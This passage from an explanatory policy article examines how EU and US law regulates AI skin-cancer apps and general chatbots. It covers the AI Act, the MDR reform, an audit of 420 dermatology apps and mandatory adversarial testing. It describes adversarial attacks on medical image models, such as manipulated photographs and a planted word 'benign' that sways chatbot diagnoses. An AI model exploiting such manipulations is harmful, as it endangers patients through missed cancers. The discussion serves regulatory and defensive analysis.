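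The European Commission may also narrow the duties. By 2 August 2027, it has to specify which AI Act requirements, including those in Article 15, makers can partly set aside because product law already gives equivalent protection. The overall level of protection must not fall. An important question for the Commission will be whether the MDR's general requirement for information security is equivalent to a rule that names adversarial examples.

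A second reform could stop Article 15 from applying directly to medical devices. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published that December, would amend the MDR and move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws. Products in Section A are subject to the Act's high-risk duties. For products in Section B, most of the Act applies only if lawmakers write similar requirements into the product law. Parliament had tried to move medical devices to Section B during the negotiations on the July amendment, but the final compromise moved only machinery.

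MedTech Europe, which represents device makers, argues that the MDR is already rigorous and that adding AI Act duties creates more administrative work and could slow patients' access to new technology. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned that devices in Section B would keep the "high-risk" label without meaningful high-risk duties, and that copying requirements into the MDR would not fix this.

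The MDR reform is still disputed and is not yet law. Parliament's health committee voted on it on 3 December 2026, and a progress report from the Council of the European Union (2026) had expected the full Parliament to vote in early 2027. On the day of the committee vote, the TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations with a commercial interest in inspections, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients.

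### What 420 dermatology apps reported

These rules protect patients only if app makers follow them. In 2024, a task force of the European Academy of Dermatology and Venereology searched the Apple and Google app stores across 44 European countries. According to Dermatology Times, the task force found 1,746 apps and included 420 in its review. Only 2% of those reviewed reported CE marking, and 10% reported complying with EU data protection law.

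Only about eight of the 420 apps (2%) reported a CE mark. That figure may make compliance look worse than it is, because many of the apps, such as general reference works and disease guides, did not need the mark as medical devices. But about 50 of the apps (12%) reported using AI, and according to Dermatology Times, 41% of those, or roughly 21, focused on diagnosing skin cancer. Even if all eight apps with a CE mark were skin cancer apps, about 13 others offered to help diagnose cancer without reporting the mark. An updated search in 2026 found 38 AI skin cancer apps.

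The reviewers counted the regulatory claims reported for each app, but did not establish whether the apps complied with the law. An app may hold a certificate that its store page does not mention, or display a mark it has no right to use. The counts also do not show how many people rely on each app or whether any app withstands a manipulated photograph. Checking the apps against EUDAMED, the EU's medical device database, would help identify missing or false marks, and laboratory tests would be needed to see how the apps handle manipulated photographs.

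Gotkine (2024), an American review in *AAD*, similarly reported that none of the AI dermatology apps it covered had FDA approval and that only two carried a disclaimer about this.

### One mole, two products

A patient might show the same mole to an app sold for detecting melanoma and to a general chatbot whose maker disclaims medical use. The table shows what device and AI law requires of each product's maker.

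| Duty | Skin cancer app | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| US: FDA authorisation before sale | Yes | No, unless the maker intends a medical use |
| US: vulnerability plan, security updates and component list | Yes | No |
| US: tests suited to manipulated inputs, poisoning and model theft | Recommended in a draft | No |
| EU: notified body assessment and CE mark | Yes | No, unless the maker intends a medical use |
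| EU: measures against adversarial examples and poisoning under Article 15 | From 2 August 2028, for new or significantly changed designs | No, unless it becomes high-risk |
| EU: adversarial testing required by name | No | Yes, for models that pose "systemic risk" |

Oddly, as the last row shows, the AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing but does not explicitly require it of makers of cancer detectors. The testing of general-purpose models concerns large-scale dangers, so a company could complete it without checking whether the word "benign" in the corner of a photograph changes the diagnosis. The chatbots in the skin study almost always gave the diagnosis that such a word suggested, yet products like them are subject to fewer medical requirements than the app.

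A developer who builds a cancer detection app on a general-purpose model takes on the legal duties for that app. The amended AI Act requires the model's supplier to agree in writing on what information and technical access it will give the developer. This should help with testing, since the developer may not be able to inspect the model without the supplier's help. Suppliers of free, open-source components other than general-purpose models are exempt. The exemption probably covers small public image networks such as MobileNet, which many phone apps build on, but developers can download and examine those themselves.

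When a company adds medical claims to its chatbot in the EU, its regulator may change as well as its duties. The EU's AI Office supervises chatbots whose makers also built the underlying model, while national authorities remain responsible for medical devices.

### Should adversarial testing be mandatory?

The best reason to require a separate test is that ordinary clinical testing can completely miss a model's vulnerability to manipulated images. The models that Finlayson and colleagues tested did well on unaltered images and failed completely under white-box attack. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argues that separately assessing the AI in cancer-detection software would duplicate existing checks without adding a meaningful one. That may be true of much of the paperwork, but a test on manipulated images would not duplicate a clinical study that used only unaltered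 ones. Patients cannot run such a test, and outside researchers often lack access to the model.

The cost depends on the test. Running standard attacks on a finished skin classifier takes an engineer and some computing time. Testing how a device responds to films on its camera lens or false signals at an electrode takes equipment and people, and the maker may have to repeat the work for each new version. A small company would find these physical tests hardest to afford. MedTech Europe has complained about the burden of the AI Act as a whole, but its complaint doesn't include a cost estimate for either kind of test.

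There is also no agreed test for resistance to adversarial manipulation. MedDeviceGuide reports that the first standard relevant to the AI Act covers quality management and entered public enquiry in October 2025, about six months after its April target. If a regulator chose one attack and one size of perturbation, makers would be encouraged to defend against only that attack, and NIST has described how stronger attacks often break such defences. The right test also depends on the product. A heart monitor might need to be tested with a fake pulse, and an AI that prescribes acne cream might need to be tested with a photograph of somebody else's face.

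The lack of known incidents is a weaker objection, since few people would recognise an attack and the FDA already tells makers not to wait for past cases. It does matter when a defence harms honest users. Suppose an app misses 10% of melanomas normally and 60% under attack, and that adversarial training brings both figures to 15%. If *p* is the share of melanoma photographs that someone attacks, the training reduces missed cancers only when

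10 + 50*p* > 15

which means that *p* must exceed 10%. Nothing suggests that attacks are anywhere near that common. A compulsory pass mark could therefore push companies into changes that cause more missed cancers than they prevent.

A duty to test and disclose would avoid that problem. The maker would state who can access the input and test the attacks those people could carry out. It would report missed disease and false alarms separately, and compare the results with those from random input changes of the same size. Regulators could require resistance to attacks where an output leads directly to a drug or a dose, and accept disclosure alone where it leads to an appointment.

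Such a duty would still apply only to companies that submit to regulation. The makers of unmarked cancer apps already ignore a much older requirement, and a new test would widen their cost advantage over competitors that comply. App stores could ask for a device registration before listing any app that claims to detect cancer. That would cost less than adversarial testing and would also protect users from apps that fail even when no one attacks them.
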